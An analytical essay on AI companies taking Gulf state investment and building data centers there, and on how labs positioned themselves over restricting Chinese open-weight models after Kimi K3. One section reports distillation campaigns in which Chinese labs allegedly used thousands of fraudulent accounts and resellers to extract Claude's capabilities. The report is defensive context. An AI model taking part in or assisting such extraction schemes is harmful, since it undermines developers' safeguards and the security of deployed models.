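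The UAE became the first partner two weeks later. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi, built with G42, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. The UAE would also invest in Stargate's American sites and become the first country to enable ChatGPT nationwide. OpenAI estimated that the cluster could serve people within 2,000 miles, up to half the world's population. The cluster is the first phase of a five-gigawatt campus, which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called the largest such deployment outside the United States.

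OpenAI's announcement described the wider program as "rooted in democratic values" and the goal as a "democratically powered AI network". That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own definition. The main local partner is a company whose chairman runs national security for an authoritarian state. OpenAI lists government first among the sectors where the UAE will use its tools, and the announcement contains no Emirati promise about how the state will treat its critics. OpenAI also published a security paper for the program, mostly about protecting its models. In it, OpenAI says that nobody will get access to the models without its approval and that it will assess the risks of each new model before deploying it. These are sensible precautions against theft, but they don't protect Emirati dissidents from their government.

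Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a conference that month that "we'll provide the engine, and they're going to be providing the steering" (Schwartz, 2025, *OpenAI wants to help countries develop their own AI capabilities*). Kwon was reassuring smaller countries that they would keep control of their own AI. But in a country that jails its critics, the government would have that control, which is what OpenAI's definition was supposed to guard against.

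The outside experts quoted in Computer Weekly's *Autocratic UAE gets democratic artificial intelligence* were mostly skeptical. Jan Völkel, a political scientist who monitors the region for a German foundation, said the government would use the technology to control citizens. The head of a political advisory firm, who thought well of how the UAE is run, expected its limits on free speech to apply to OpenAI's models too. An engineer working on AI in the country said OpenAI made the deal because it was losing business from banks and others that local laws stopped from sending data abroad. OpenAI and G42 didn't comment.

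After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces, and in March it damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a potential target. By September, Emirati officials were planning to spread the project's later phases around the country and put some facilities underground, according to a Reuters report, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026). People briefed on the plans expected the $30 billion first phase to go ahead with extra protection. G42 said work was progressing as planned, and OpenAI also reported good progress.

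By early December a G42 subsidiary had finished the two buildings that will hold the first 200 megawatts and was starting to commission them, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, reported a series of new OpenAI agreements in Abu Dhabi. Funds in the region were reportedly discussing a share in a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion.

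### A refusal that cost little

Anthropic's 2024 decision to turn away Saudi money looks like a sacrifice for principle. FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange, had bought a stake in Anthropic for $500 million, and its value had grown to more than $1 billion. When the stake came up for sale, Anthropic ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds, as The Decoder's *OpenAI rival Anthropic seeks new investors* reported.

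But the proceeds were going to FTX's customers and other buyers wanted the shares, so Anthropic lost no cash by refusing one buyer. Mubadala in Abu Dhabi bought the largest part of the shares. Anthropic's founders had the right to reject investors and evidently didn't use it against Mubadala. So the company wasn't refusing all Gulf autocracies, and its refusal of one is weak evidence of conviction.

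### Amodei's memo, argument by argument

In July 2025 Amodei told Anthropic's staff in a Slack message that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. *Wired* obtained the message, and other outlets quoted it at length.

His main argument was about scale. *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (Kurko, 2025) quotes him as writing that the Middle East had "easily $100B or more" to invest, and that without this money it would be "substantially harder to stay on the frontier". By comparison, Anthropic had raised $3.5 billion that March.

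Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, admitted that the investments would enrich "dictators" and said he wasn't thrilled about it. But The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* quotes him as saying that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" is a difficult principle to run a business on. Few people would defend a rule that strict, since a company with public shareholders can't choose them all. His critics object more narrowly to Anthropic choosing a fund whose chairman is a security chief with a history of surveillance.

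Amodei's most substantial argument distinguishes accepting Gulf investment from building data centers in the region. He thought it dangerous to put key AI hardware under authoritarian governments, but believed Anthropic could keep an investment "purely financial". Tangermann reports in *Leaked Slack Messages Show CEO of “Ethical AI” Startup Anthropic* that Amodei even considered selling Claude in the region a "pure positive", if Anthropic built no data centers there and enforced its rules on acceptable use. This fits what he has said about China since at least 2023. If access to chips decides who has powerful AI, a government with a data center on its soil could seize it or threaten to switch it off, which a minority shareholder couldn't do.

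He then described how the distinction might fail. A fund that may invest in future rounds has "some soft power", he wrote, because the company will want to keep it happy. He worried that Anthropic might not get the largest sums without agreeing to other things. Anthropic has since reduced this risk. Its founders hold a majority of the votes on most matters, and it has depended less on private rounds since it went public in November 2026.

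Finally, he blamed a "race to the bottom" in which companies gained by getting closer to Gulf governments. He thought Washington should have prevented it and that a single company could do little once it had begun. This is a respectable argument about collective action. Someone can favor a higher tax on everybody without volunteering to pay it alone, and Anthropic's refusal wouldn't have kept Abu Dhabi out of American AI, because MGX had already invested in OpenAI. A campaign for a law barring every lab from taking such money would have shown that he meant it, but the proposals Anthropic is known for are about who gets chips.

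Amodei expected accusations of hypocrisy and dismissed them in advance as a "comms headache" caused by a "very stupid" press. He had reason to sound troubled, since he was writing to employees, some of whom had presumably joined because of the company's stated principles. Even so, the memo is franker than anything OpenAI has published about Stargate UAE.

### The money arrives

Anthropic (2025) named the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) as a significant investor in its $13 billion round that September. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) described Middle Eastern sovereign wealth as a source of capital Anthropic had previously ignored. In February, Anthropic (2026) announced its next round, of $30 billion, which MGX helped lead and QIA also joined. Both funds joined the $65 billion round in May, according to Anthropic (2026) and, in QIA's case,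 Zawya.

MGX bought more shares when Anthropic went public. Varghese reported in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* that MGX had an unrealized gain of about $20 billion on its stake at the close on November 19. The gain is one measure of how much an authoritarian state has benefited from Anthropic's success.

The other labs have taken Gulf money too. MGX helped lead a $122 billion round at OpenAI and joined a $20 billion round at xAI. QIA and Humain, an AI company backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign fund, have also invested in xAI.

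| Company | Gulf investors | Computing in the Gulf |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | MGX | Stargate UAE; runs open models from Saudi data centers |
| Anthropic | MGX, QIA | None announced |
| xAI | MGX, QIA, Humain | Plans to train models in Saudi Arabia |

These deals are less awkward for Musk than for his competitors, because his companies haven't promised to spread democracy and so don't contradict themselves by taking Saudi money. When they have used China to support their plans, they have argued for American competitiveness, as when SpaceX compared American and Chinese electricity supplies.

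### Was the principle ever meant?

Matthew Tokson, a University of Utah law professor who studies AI and security, sees Anthropic's willingness to be partly owned by Abu Dhabi's government as a sign that its arguments rest on "a cynical policy position" more than on real feeling about democracy. He told The Intercept that Abu Dhabi, like China, makes extensive use of AI surveillance. He attributes Anthropic's rhetoric to a wish for light regulation, though he generally agrees with the company about restricting chip exports to China. Anthropic declined to comment on the article.

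Tokson has found a real inconsistency, but the motive he suggests doesn't fit Anthropic well. The company has asked for mandatory safety tests and paid to help candidates who favor regulation. A cynic would also have had no need to write a memo telling his own staff that Gulf data centers were dangerous, when OpenAI had just agreed to build one, or to describe his future investors as dictators. The memo reads more like the work of someone who holds a principle but has decided that staying in business at the frontier matters more. That is still a damaging admission, because it means putting other people's freedom second when enough money is at stake.

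Tokson's inference fits OpenAI better. OpenAI's security paper lists three aims for the overseas program: to keep the company's lead in technology, to build an international coalition to promote "U.S.-built democratic AI", and to keep the most advanced AI infrastructure in America. A partner could help with all three without being a democracy. In practice, "democratic" seems to describe where the AI comes from, so replacing it with "American" throughout the paper would change very little.

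Altman has also called Tahnoon a "dear personal friend", according to Phenomenal World. Chief executives have to be polite about their partners, and Amodei used the word "dictators" only in private. Still, nobody has produced evidence that Altman worried, even privately, about the Emirati government's use of AI.

### Is China in a class of its own?

Both companies could answer that they regard China as a far greater threat than a small autocracy. The UAE has roughly ten million people and depends on American chips, so it couldn't achieve lasting military superiority over the United States, which is what Amodei says he fears most. On this view, taking money from MGX to stay ahead of Beijing is like allying with one unpleasant government against a more dangerous one, as democracies have often done.

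This reading explains much of Amodei's record, including his steady support for chip controls. But in *Machines of Loving Grace*, he argued that democracies had to set the terms for powerful AI both to avoid being overpowered and "to prevent human rights abuses within authoritarian countries". The UAE is too small and weak to overpower democracies, but a small, weak state can still torture its own citizens. Anthropic's May 2026 policy paper also warns about authoritarian governments in general, although it concentrates on China.

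Anthropic's rules for customers show the same gap. Anthropic restricts Chinese-controlled companies on the grounds that an authoritarian state can make them hand over data. That reasoning applies even more strongly to G42, whose chairman is the official who might make the demand. Yet The Intercept found internet records suggesting that G42 and MGX had set up their systems so that staff could use Claude, though the records don't show what anyone used it for. If the rule exists because China is America's adversary, Anthropic has applied it consistently, but then the real test is whether a state is an adversary, not whether it is authoritarian.

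OpenAI has more trouble with this defense, because Altman wrote in 2024 that there was "no third option" besides democratic and authoritarian AI. A cluster that runs American models in partnership with an authoritarian government's own AI company looks very much like a third option. Altman could reasonably prefer it to a Chinese-built cluster, but he would have to give up the claim that there are only two options.

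### Keeping the Gulf from Chinese suppliers

The best defense of Stargate UAE is that if American companies don't supply the Gulf, Chinese ones will, and Beijing will gain customers and influence there. That argument has little to do with democracy. Computer Weekly reported that governments in the Middle East and Asia were already running open models from DeepSeek and Alibaba on their own machines, because data laws kept them from using American services hosted abroad. A cluster in Abu Dhabi removes that obstacle for OpenAI.

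American pressure has also partly worked. G42 gave up its Huawei chips and its shares in Chinese companies before Microsoft invested. The UAE later agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for Nvidia's chips and other American technology, according to The Straits Times. Valentin Weber, who studies China's exports of surveillance technology at the German Council on Foreign Relations, expected American involvement to reduce the UAE's use of Chinese products, but he expected the Chinese AI already in its public surveillance systems to stay for some time.

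Saudi Arabia has kept more of its Chinese connections while buying American chips. Its state oil company runs DeepSeek's models in its data centers, and a subsidiary of its sovereign fund has a $2 billion joint venture with the Chinese computer maker Lenovo. So a deal with an American company doesn't automatically displace Chinese suppliers, though it can when Washington makes that a condition, as it did with G42.

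This defense supports the market-share version of the China argument but not the repression version, because an Emirati dissident is no safer if an American model reads their messages instead of a Chinese one. It also helps OpenAI and Microsoft more than Anthropic, because MGX doesn't replace a Chinese supplier when it buys Anthropic shares, although that money might otherwise have gone to a Chinese lab.

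Schwartz reported that some China hawks opposed OpenAI's project from the start on national security grounds, and that David Sacks answered that the investment was "hugely beneficial for the United States". That clearly follows from Sacks's view of the race, since the project means more sales of American chips and models. The hawks can argue that chips or know-how might leak to China, given G42's past and the UAE's continuing military cooperation with Beijing. They could also cite Amodei's view that hardware in an autocracy is dangerous even if none of it reaches China.

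Critics can also point to the war. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has been a target during the conflict. A leader who expected computing power to decide the balance between nations would surely hesitate to put it within range of Iranian missiles. But one gigawatt is only a tenth of the capacity that OpenAI had, by the fall of 2025, committed to build under Stargate.

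OpenAI also relies on the government's approval, saying it developed the deal "in close coordination with the U.S. government". That approval is weaker evidence of a careful security judgment because the president's family has business with the other side. Phenomenal World, drawing on reports in the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times*, describes two investments in World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company led by the Trump and Witkoff families. Tahnoon's representatives paid $500 million for 49% of it shortly before the inauguration, and MGX committed another $2 billion two weeks before Trump's visit to the Gulf. This doesn't prove that the investments secured the chips. Biden's officials had also courted Tahnoon, arranging for him to meet executives from Microsoft, Google and OpenAI in June 2023.

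### The frontier argument has no stopping point

Amodei argues that democracies need to lead in AI, that leading takes enormous sums, and that the Gulf has them. That justifies Anthropic taking Qatari money only if it also matters which American company leads. If Anthropic had run short of money in 2025, the companies most likely to benefit were OpenAI, Google and xAI, which are also American, so China would have gained little. Amodei presumably thinks the choice of company matters because he trusts Anthropic to be more careful. He may be right, but that is a belief about Anthropic rather than China, and the founders of any company would find it easy to believe the same of their own.

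OpenAI's version is more direct, because Emirati money helps pay for data centers in the United States. It is less clear how badly OpenAI needed that money, since Lehane said in October 2025 that Stargate's fundraising was ahead of schedule. But some of the money Stargate had raised may have been Emirati, because MGX was one of its original backers.

Even with the missing step supplied, the frontier argument would justify almost any profitable deal, because the money would help a lab keep up. It would justify building a data center in Abu Dhabi, which Amodei calls dangerous, and selling Claude to the Emirati security services or to the Chinese-controlled companies that Anthropic turns away. It would even have justified OpenAI's early "countries plan". Amodei rejects most of these, so his limits must have some other basis. Because the argument would justify bad deals as well as good ones,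 it can't show that a particular deal is good for democracy.

Anthropic's claim that it needed Gulf money was plausible in July 2025, because its competitors already had Gulf backing and its revenue was running at only about $5 billion a year. The claim was much weaker by May 2026, when revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year and the company could name dozens of other investors. Mowshowitz calculates from the October prospectus that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. The Gulf funds' share of the $95 billion raised in the two 2026 rounds isn't public. If it was a fifth, a figure chosen only for illustration, Anthropic would still have had $112 billion without their money.

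Amodei could reply that the company has committed to spending far more than it has. Mowshowitz puts its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, and *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Commitments that large make raising almost any amount of money look reasonable. But a lab that commits to more computing whenever it raises more money will always need another investor, so the argument that it needs the money to stay at the frontier will always apply.

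### Limits that outsiders could check

A lab could make the argument testable by saying in advance which deals it would refuse, specifically enough that outsiders could tell if it broke its word. Anthropic could promise to take money from authoritarian states only when a funding round would otherwise fall short, which would probably have ruled out MGX in 2026. It could publish how much of the company those states' funds own, cap the total, and disclose any rights that came with the shares. It could also extend its rule on Chinese-controlled customers to any company that a foreign security chief runs. G42 would then lose access to Claude, and Anthropic would lose some revenue and perhaps an investor's goodwill.

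OpenAI could apply its own definition of democratic AI by publishing every change the Emirati government requests to ChatGPT, letting independent auditors examine how state agencies use its models, and committing to cut off agencies that use the models against dissidents. Without measures like these, nobody outside the partnership can tell whether Stargate UAE prevents a government from using AI to amass control or helps it.

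Amodei has already set one limit that outsiders can check, which is that Anthropic won't build data centers in the Gulf. The company appears to have kept to it. The computing deals it announced in May 2026 were with Amazon, Google, Broadcom and SpaceX, and it described none of them as being in the region. In August it arranged for the investors Macquarie and GIC to pay for new data centers in the United States, according to *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them* (Dina, 2026). The limit may have been easy to keep while others were willing to build for Anthropic at home. It would be harder to keep if a Gulf fund offered a very large investment on condition that some of the computers went to Abu Dhabi, which is roughly the offer Amodei told his staff he was worried about.

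## Does each company's position follow its business model?

Within two weeks of the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, most of the large American AI companies had said whether the US government should restrict Chinese open-weight models. Because they were answering the same question after the same news, their differences are easier to trace to their businesses than differences between statements made years apart.

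### Kimi K3 and the talk of a ban

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16 and promised to publish its 2.8 trillion weights on July 27. On Arena, a site where people compare models' answers without knowing which model wrote them, developers preferred K3 to every leading American model for front-end coding, the visible part of websites and apps. K3 wasn't very cheap. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) put its price at about $12 per million tokens (the fragments of text that labs charge for), close to that of Anthropic's mid-range models. Three days after the release, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers because it didn't have enough computing power to serve them, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

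For labs that sell closed models, a strong model that anyone can run is a serious competitor. K3 was less clearly a security emergency. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that British and American government testers found it significantly weaker at hacking than other frontier models. Labs could still have a safety reason to oppose open models, because nobody can withdraw one that turns out to be dangerous. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, therefore went too far in thinking that the labs' chief executives would have little reason to lobby against open models unless they saw a competitive threat. But the test results suggest that K3 was a bigger threat to the labs' sales than to the country's computer security.

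By July 20 some officials were again considering a ban on advanced Chinese models, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). In 2025 the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese labs on its Entity List, which would have cut off American access to their models without a license. The White House had also considered holding American companies liable for security breaches if they hosted Chinese models. Officials who worried about stifling innovation stopped both plans. A source told Axios that every three to five months, leading AI labs or their allies brought the administration an idea for banning open models, but Axios didn't name the labs.

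OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning officials about open models at the time. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, Amodei is concerned that developers can't update safeguards or cut off a user once the weights are public. OpenAI's spokesperson was milder, saying that Chinese advances were "not an argument against openness" but showed the need for a national framework. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Quietly Teaming Up in Washington* reported that the two companies, otherwise bitter rivals, were lobbying on a shared agenda that included raising alarms about Chinese open models.

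Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, gave a more economic reason in a post on X. He called open models "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage companies from investing in AI, and he feared this would lead to a state-run "full AI communism". According to The AI Daily Brief, he guessed that officials would eventually realize they didn't need a ban, since agencies could create enough regulatory doubt to scare regulated firms away from Chinese models. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI strategy lead pushes for regulatory pressure on Chinese open-weight models* (2026), relaying a TechCrunch story, treated this as advocacy and said Ball retracted it after criticism. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* describes him as personally supportive of open models, so the post is weak evidence of what OpenAI wanted, though it is better evidence that someone senior there saw open models as a threat to the spending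 the company depends on.

### The letter that left out China

On July 24 Huang used his first post on X to share an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Its signatories argued that open models lower costs, free customers from depending on one supplier and help defenders find security flaws. They acknowledged that developers cannot control weights after releasing them, but asked Washington to avoid "premature restrictions". They also defended distillation as a widely used technique and wanted targeted remedies for unlawful copying. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that Microsoft led the effort and that 235 companies had signed by early August.

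The companies' letter didn't mention China or Moonshot, although a Chinese model had prompted the dispute (Shepard, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*). Some of the signatories had cited China before. In 2025, Meta warned that restricting American open models would let DeepSeek set the world's standard. But in July 2026 China was the best argument for restrictions, so the companies had good reason to leave it out. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, noted a "huge overlap" between the best open models and the best Chinese ones. A letter defending only American open models would have satisfied the China hawks, but it would have been less useful to companies that wanted to keep using K3.

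Google and OpenAI first abstained, then signed over the following weekend. Amazon had still not signed on July 27 but did so later. Anthropic never signed, and Amodei replied on July 27 with a statement that rejected a ban but asked for chip controls, a crackdown on distillation and mandatory testing.

*Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, The Decoder's summary of a *New York Times* investigation, reports that senior officials had discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist and stopping American cloud companies from doing business with Chinese makers of open models. OpenAI and Anthropic pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals on national security grounds. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta organized a response because they feared that the two companies would convince the White House and lock in their market position. Christopher Padilla,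 a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight" that was mostly about money and market power.

The administration backed off, and in August it adopted a voluntary process for reviewing closed models before release and left open models alone. It had still not decided what to do about Chinese ones, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

### What each company sells and what it did

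| Company | What it sells | What its interest predicts | What it did | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chips | Oppose limits on open models | Launched the letter; praised Chinese models | Good |
| Meta | Advertising | Oppose limits | Signed at once | Good |
| Microsoft | Software and cloud computing; has a stake in OpenAI | Unclear | Led the letter | Depends on which business counts |
| Google | Advertising, cloud computing and closed models; gives away smaller open ones | Unclear | Signed after abstaining | Depends on which business counts |
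| OpenAI | Closed models; gives away some open ones | Favor limits | Warned officials, then signed | Poor for the signature |
| Anthropic | Closed models | Favor limits, including a ban | Warned officials, rejected a ban, didn't sign | Poor for the ban |

Nvidia's Huang has said that American companies shouldn't fear using "excellent" Chinese models, according to Semafor's *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI* (2026). Nvidia's position fits its business best, because anyone who runs an open model needs chips. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, adds that OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to depend less on Nvidia, partly by building their own chips, so users of open models may become Nvidia's main customers.

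He has even more at stake in chip exports. Nvidia could make as much as $50 billion in a year from selling AI chips to China, according to *Nvidia comes out swinging as Congress weighs limits on China*. When Republicans in Congress proposed that chipmakers offer their products to American buyers before Chinese ones, Nvidia attacked the plan as the work of "doomers". Huang may well believe, as Sacks does, that exports keep the world dependent on American hardware. But his statements in July reveal little about what he believes, because none of them would have lost Nvidia a sale.

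Cheap models hurt companies that depend on selling them, but Meta loses little because it makes its money from advertising. Zuckerberg said open source was important for "preventing centralization". He has kept to this position even though Meta now builds closed models too. This is only slight evidence that he is sincere, because Meta's models trail OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and a company that is behind benefits when no competitor can secure a lasting lead.

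Microsoft and Google show how easily critics can find a commercial motive for any position. Microsoft led the letter, which its cloud business could explain because cloud customers want a choice of models and officials were considering limits on cloud companies. Its investment in OpenAI could have explained silence just as well. Google has closed models to protect, but it also has a cloud business, and Hassabis said people had downloaded its open Gemma models more than 300 million times, according to Benzinga's *Sundar Pichai Backs Jensen Huang's Open-Weight AI Push as OpenAI Joins Letter* (2026). Ten days before the letter, Hassabis had proposed an industry-funded body, under federal oversight, to test frontier models before release. Google's interests could explain either signing or abstaining, so its signature isn't evidence for or against the commercial explanation.

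### Why would OpenAI sign?

A ban on Chinese open models would have removed some of OpenAI's cheapest competition. But OpenAI's Brockman told reporters on July 23 that "having more models is a good thing", and the company signed within days.

Forlini suggests that OpenAI was more afraid of officials deciding which models companies may offer. OpenAI had needed to work closely with the government before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in June, a few weeks after Washington forced two of Anthropic's models off the market. A government that gets used to banning Chinese models might find it easier to delay American ones.

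OpenAI has also seen commercial uses for openness. In October 2022 Altman emailed his board that he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". The email came out in Musk's lawsuit, and Willison (2026) republished it. When OpenAI released open-weight models in August 2025, it kept important design details secret, according to Fortune (2025), so competitors could use the models without learning how its best ones worked.

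Signing also required little of OpenAI. The letter did not commit signatories to releasing anything, and its passage on unlawful copying left OpenAI free to keep complaining about Chinese distillation. The signature came after Ball's post had embarrassed the company and while, according to The Information, OpenAI was privately raising alarms about Chinese open models. It does not fit the simplest commercial explanation well, but it is little evidence that Altman cares about openness.

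### Why would Anthropic reject a ban?

Anthropic had more to gain from a ban than OpenAI did, because coding drives much of Anthropic's growth and K3 did best at coding. But in Anthropic's statement, Amodei argued that a ban wouldn't stop attackers, who are "unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

He refused to sign because he doubted that open models help defenders more than attackers. In biology, he feared that someone could use a capable model to make a pandemic virus quickly from widely available materials, while a defense would take years. He wanted tests to settle such questions before release. That objection fits his long-standing worries about misuse and also suits a company that sells closed models.

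The commercial explanation for his position is that he could give up the ban and lose little, because his other proposals would hold back the same competitors. A crackdown on distillation might even lead to a ban indirectly. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and the Entity List were "on the table" for Chinese companies that distill American models on an industrial scale, and listing Moonshot would cut off Americans' access to K3 without a license.

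Mandatory testing leads to a similar problem. Amodei wants it for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and says even Beijing would need to take part. If Moonshot refused, Washington would have to either let an untested model circulate or ban American businesses from using it, and Amodei has said such a ban would do nothing about the danger. He doesn't say which he would choose.

His claim that Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open-weight models is also narrow enough to be consistent with the *Times* report that the company sought restrictions on Chinese rivals. Even so, he wrote that a ban would help his company and wouldn't address his most serious security concerns, and opponents of a ban can now quote him. If he had only wanted protection from competitors, he could have stayed silent and let the hawks in the administration get it for him. His statement is modest evidence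 of conviction, and better evidence than OpenAI's signature, though he made it only after critics had accused him of seeking a ban.

### The distillation accusations

Anthropic first named Chinese companies in February 2026. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it said that three labs had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for only about 150,000.

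The labs allegedly bought access to Anthropic's models from resellers, since Anthropic doesn't sell to China. The resellers spread requests across thousands of accounts and mixed them with ordinary traffic. Anthropic says it traced the campaigns through internet addresses and account data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

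Anthropic made a larger accusation in a June 10 letter to the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee. It said operators linked to Alibaba had held more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. That is about 640,000 a day. The operators targeted software engineering and the ability to carry out long tasks, Claude's most commercially valuable skills, as The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* noted.

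Other companies have made similar claims. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* reports that OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, and that Google documented attempts to extract Gemini's capabilities. In July the White House accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable to build K3. Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had drawn on OpenAI's. China's Commerce Ministry denied the charge and argued that distillation is common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*.

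The copying probably happened, but that doesn't show why Anthropic publicized it. The company was preparing to go public. Jay Ritter, an expert on stock offerings, said in *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) that the news could make Anthropic look strategically important or make investors doubt its future profits. He expected the doubts to matter more. If he was right, that is some evidence against the idea that Anthropic made the accusation to impress investors. The accusation could still have helped the company get protection from Washington.

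Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, urged Congress to respond to distillation with export controls on advanced computing power. But Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce official, told Osmonbekov that sending questions to a model over the internet isn't exporting it, so existing controls don't apply. Anthropic argues that distilling at scale still takes advanced chips, and that Chinese labs' fast progress depends significantly on copying and so doesn't show that the controls have failed.

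That argument may be right, but it makes the case for chip controls hard to refute, because supporters can credit the controls if Chinese labs fall behind and blame copying if they catch up. An estimate of how much K3 or DeepSeek's models gained from distillation would make the case testable, but Just Security concedes that outsiders can hardly measure this.

Critics also called the complaint hypocritical. Five months earlier, Anthropic had agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had downloaded pirated books for training (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*). The comparison is embarrassing for a company that complains of lost property, but it matters less to the security argument that copies lose Claude's safeguards and may reach the Chinese army. Amodei has limited his demand to operations backed by an authoritarian state. If Anthropic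 starts asking for the same penalties against American startups that distill Claude, the commercial explanation will look much stronger.

### Is Anthropic after regulatory capture?

Sacks saw K3 as proof of what he had been saying about Anthropic. On July 19 he wrote that the two leading closed labs, "already a duopoly" in revenue, wanted the government to eliminate their open competitors. He could point to a June proposal from Anthropic, reported by Axios, to give the government standing authority to block frontier models that fail independent safety tests, with penalties tied to a company's global revenue.

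In August the investor Gavin Baker went further on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. He said people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. An Anthropic executive called this "complete and utter nonsense". Amodei replied that his proposals burden frontier companies and exempt smaller ones. Kahn reports that Amodei also conceded that AI tends to concentrate economic power, because powerful models need so much computing, and said open models only partly solve this because they need it too.

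The lobbying that The Information described complicates that defense. OpenAI and Anthropic wanted the government to also review models from Meta and Musk's company, which were both behind them. Sacks would expect this from companies trying to burden their rivals. But the two labs also discussed using a test of dangerous capabilities to decide which models need a longer review. Someone who cares about safety would want a rule that depends on what a model can do. Some rivals wanted the government to concentrate on OpenAI and Anthropic, which was at least as self-serving.

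Anthropic's support for strict state rules is harder to explain as regulatory capture. In Massachusetts, it backed a bill that would require independent tests every six months and let the state's attorney general sue companies that didn't comply. OpenAI endorsed a weaker version without those provisions. If tough rules mainly protect the leading closed labs, OpenAI should have wanted them too. Perhaps Anthropic has already done much of the safety work such a law would require, so compliance would cost it less. That would be an advantage, but a company might also do the work early because it thinks the work is necessary.

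Another reason Kahn finds the capture argument unconvincing is that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000. The comparison is limited, since opening a restaurant doesn't take billions of dollars, but Sacks does have to show that testing would shut out competitors that can afford the computing. His best example is a large American developer of open models, which would have to take the tests while Moonshot ignored them.

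### Musk's milder tone

Tesla makes a large share of its cars in Shanghai and sells many of them in China, so Beijing can hurt Musk in a way it can't hurt Altman or Amodei, who don't sell their models there. Musk is also gentler about China than they are, as we would expect if interest drives what executives say. In a public online discussion with two members of Congress in July 2023, he called himself broadly pro-China, acknowledged his business interests there and said Beijing was open to cooperating on AI rules. Amodei writes of permanent military superiority and Altman has written of authoritarian AI, while China appears in SpaceX's prospectus as a country that is adding electricity faster than America.

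Musk sounded more alarmed in his private warning to OpenAI's founders in 2017, before Tesla had a factory in China. He may have changed his mind since, but the factory also gave him a strong reason not to voice such concerns.

In July 2026 Musk wrote of "overwhelming support for open source", and SpaceX signed the letter. This position too suits his business interests. xAI was behind the leading closed labs, and the coding tool Cursor, which SpaceX has since bought, had built a product on one of Moonshot's open models, according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*. Musk and Huang have the most business to lose in China and are the least inclined to call it a threat. Executives who deal with Chinese customers and officials may also fear the country less because they know it better.

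### Did the beliefs or the businesses come first?

Business models explain the two camps in July fairly well. Companies that sell chips, cloud computing or advertising, or that were behind in the race, defended open models, while the two that rely mainly on selling closed models warned about open ones. *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (Artzi, 2026) concluded that self-interest on all sides had taken over the debate. But counting Musk's company, only three of the seven companies took the public position that their commercial interests clearly predicted. Microsoft's and Google's interests didn't clearly favor either position, and OpenAI's signature and Anthropic's rejection of a ban were contrary to what their interests would predict.

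OpenAI and Anthropic are the most useful pair to compare because their businesses are so similar. Both sell closed models to the same kinds of customers, need enormous amounts of computing power and were preparing to go public. Yet only one signed the letter, they backed different bills in Massachusetts, and Altman dislikes chip controls that Amodei has supported for years. OpenAI differs from Anthropic in building data centers abroad and releasing some open models. Those differences can account for part of the disagreement over exports, but they don't explain why Anthropic would want tougher tests for its own products.

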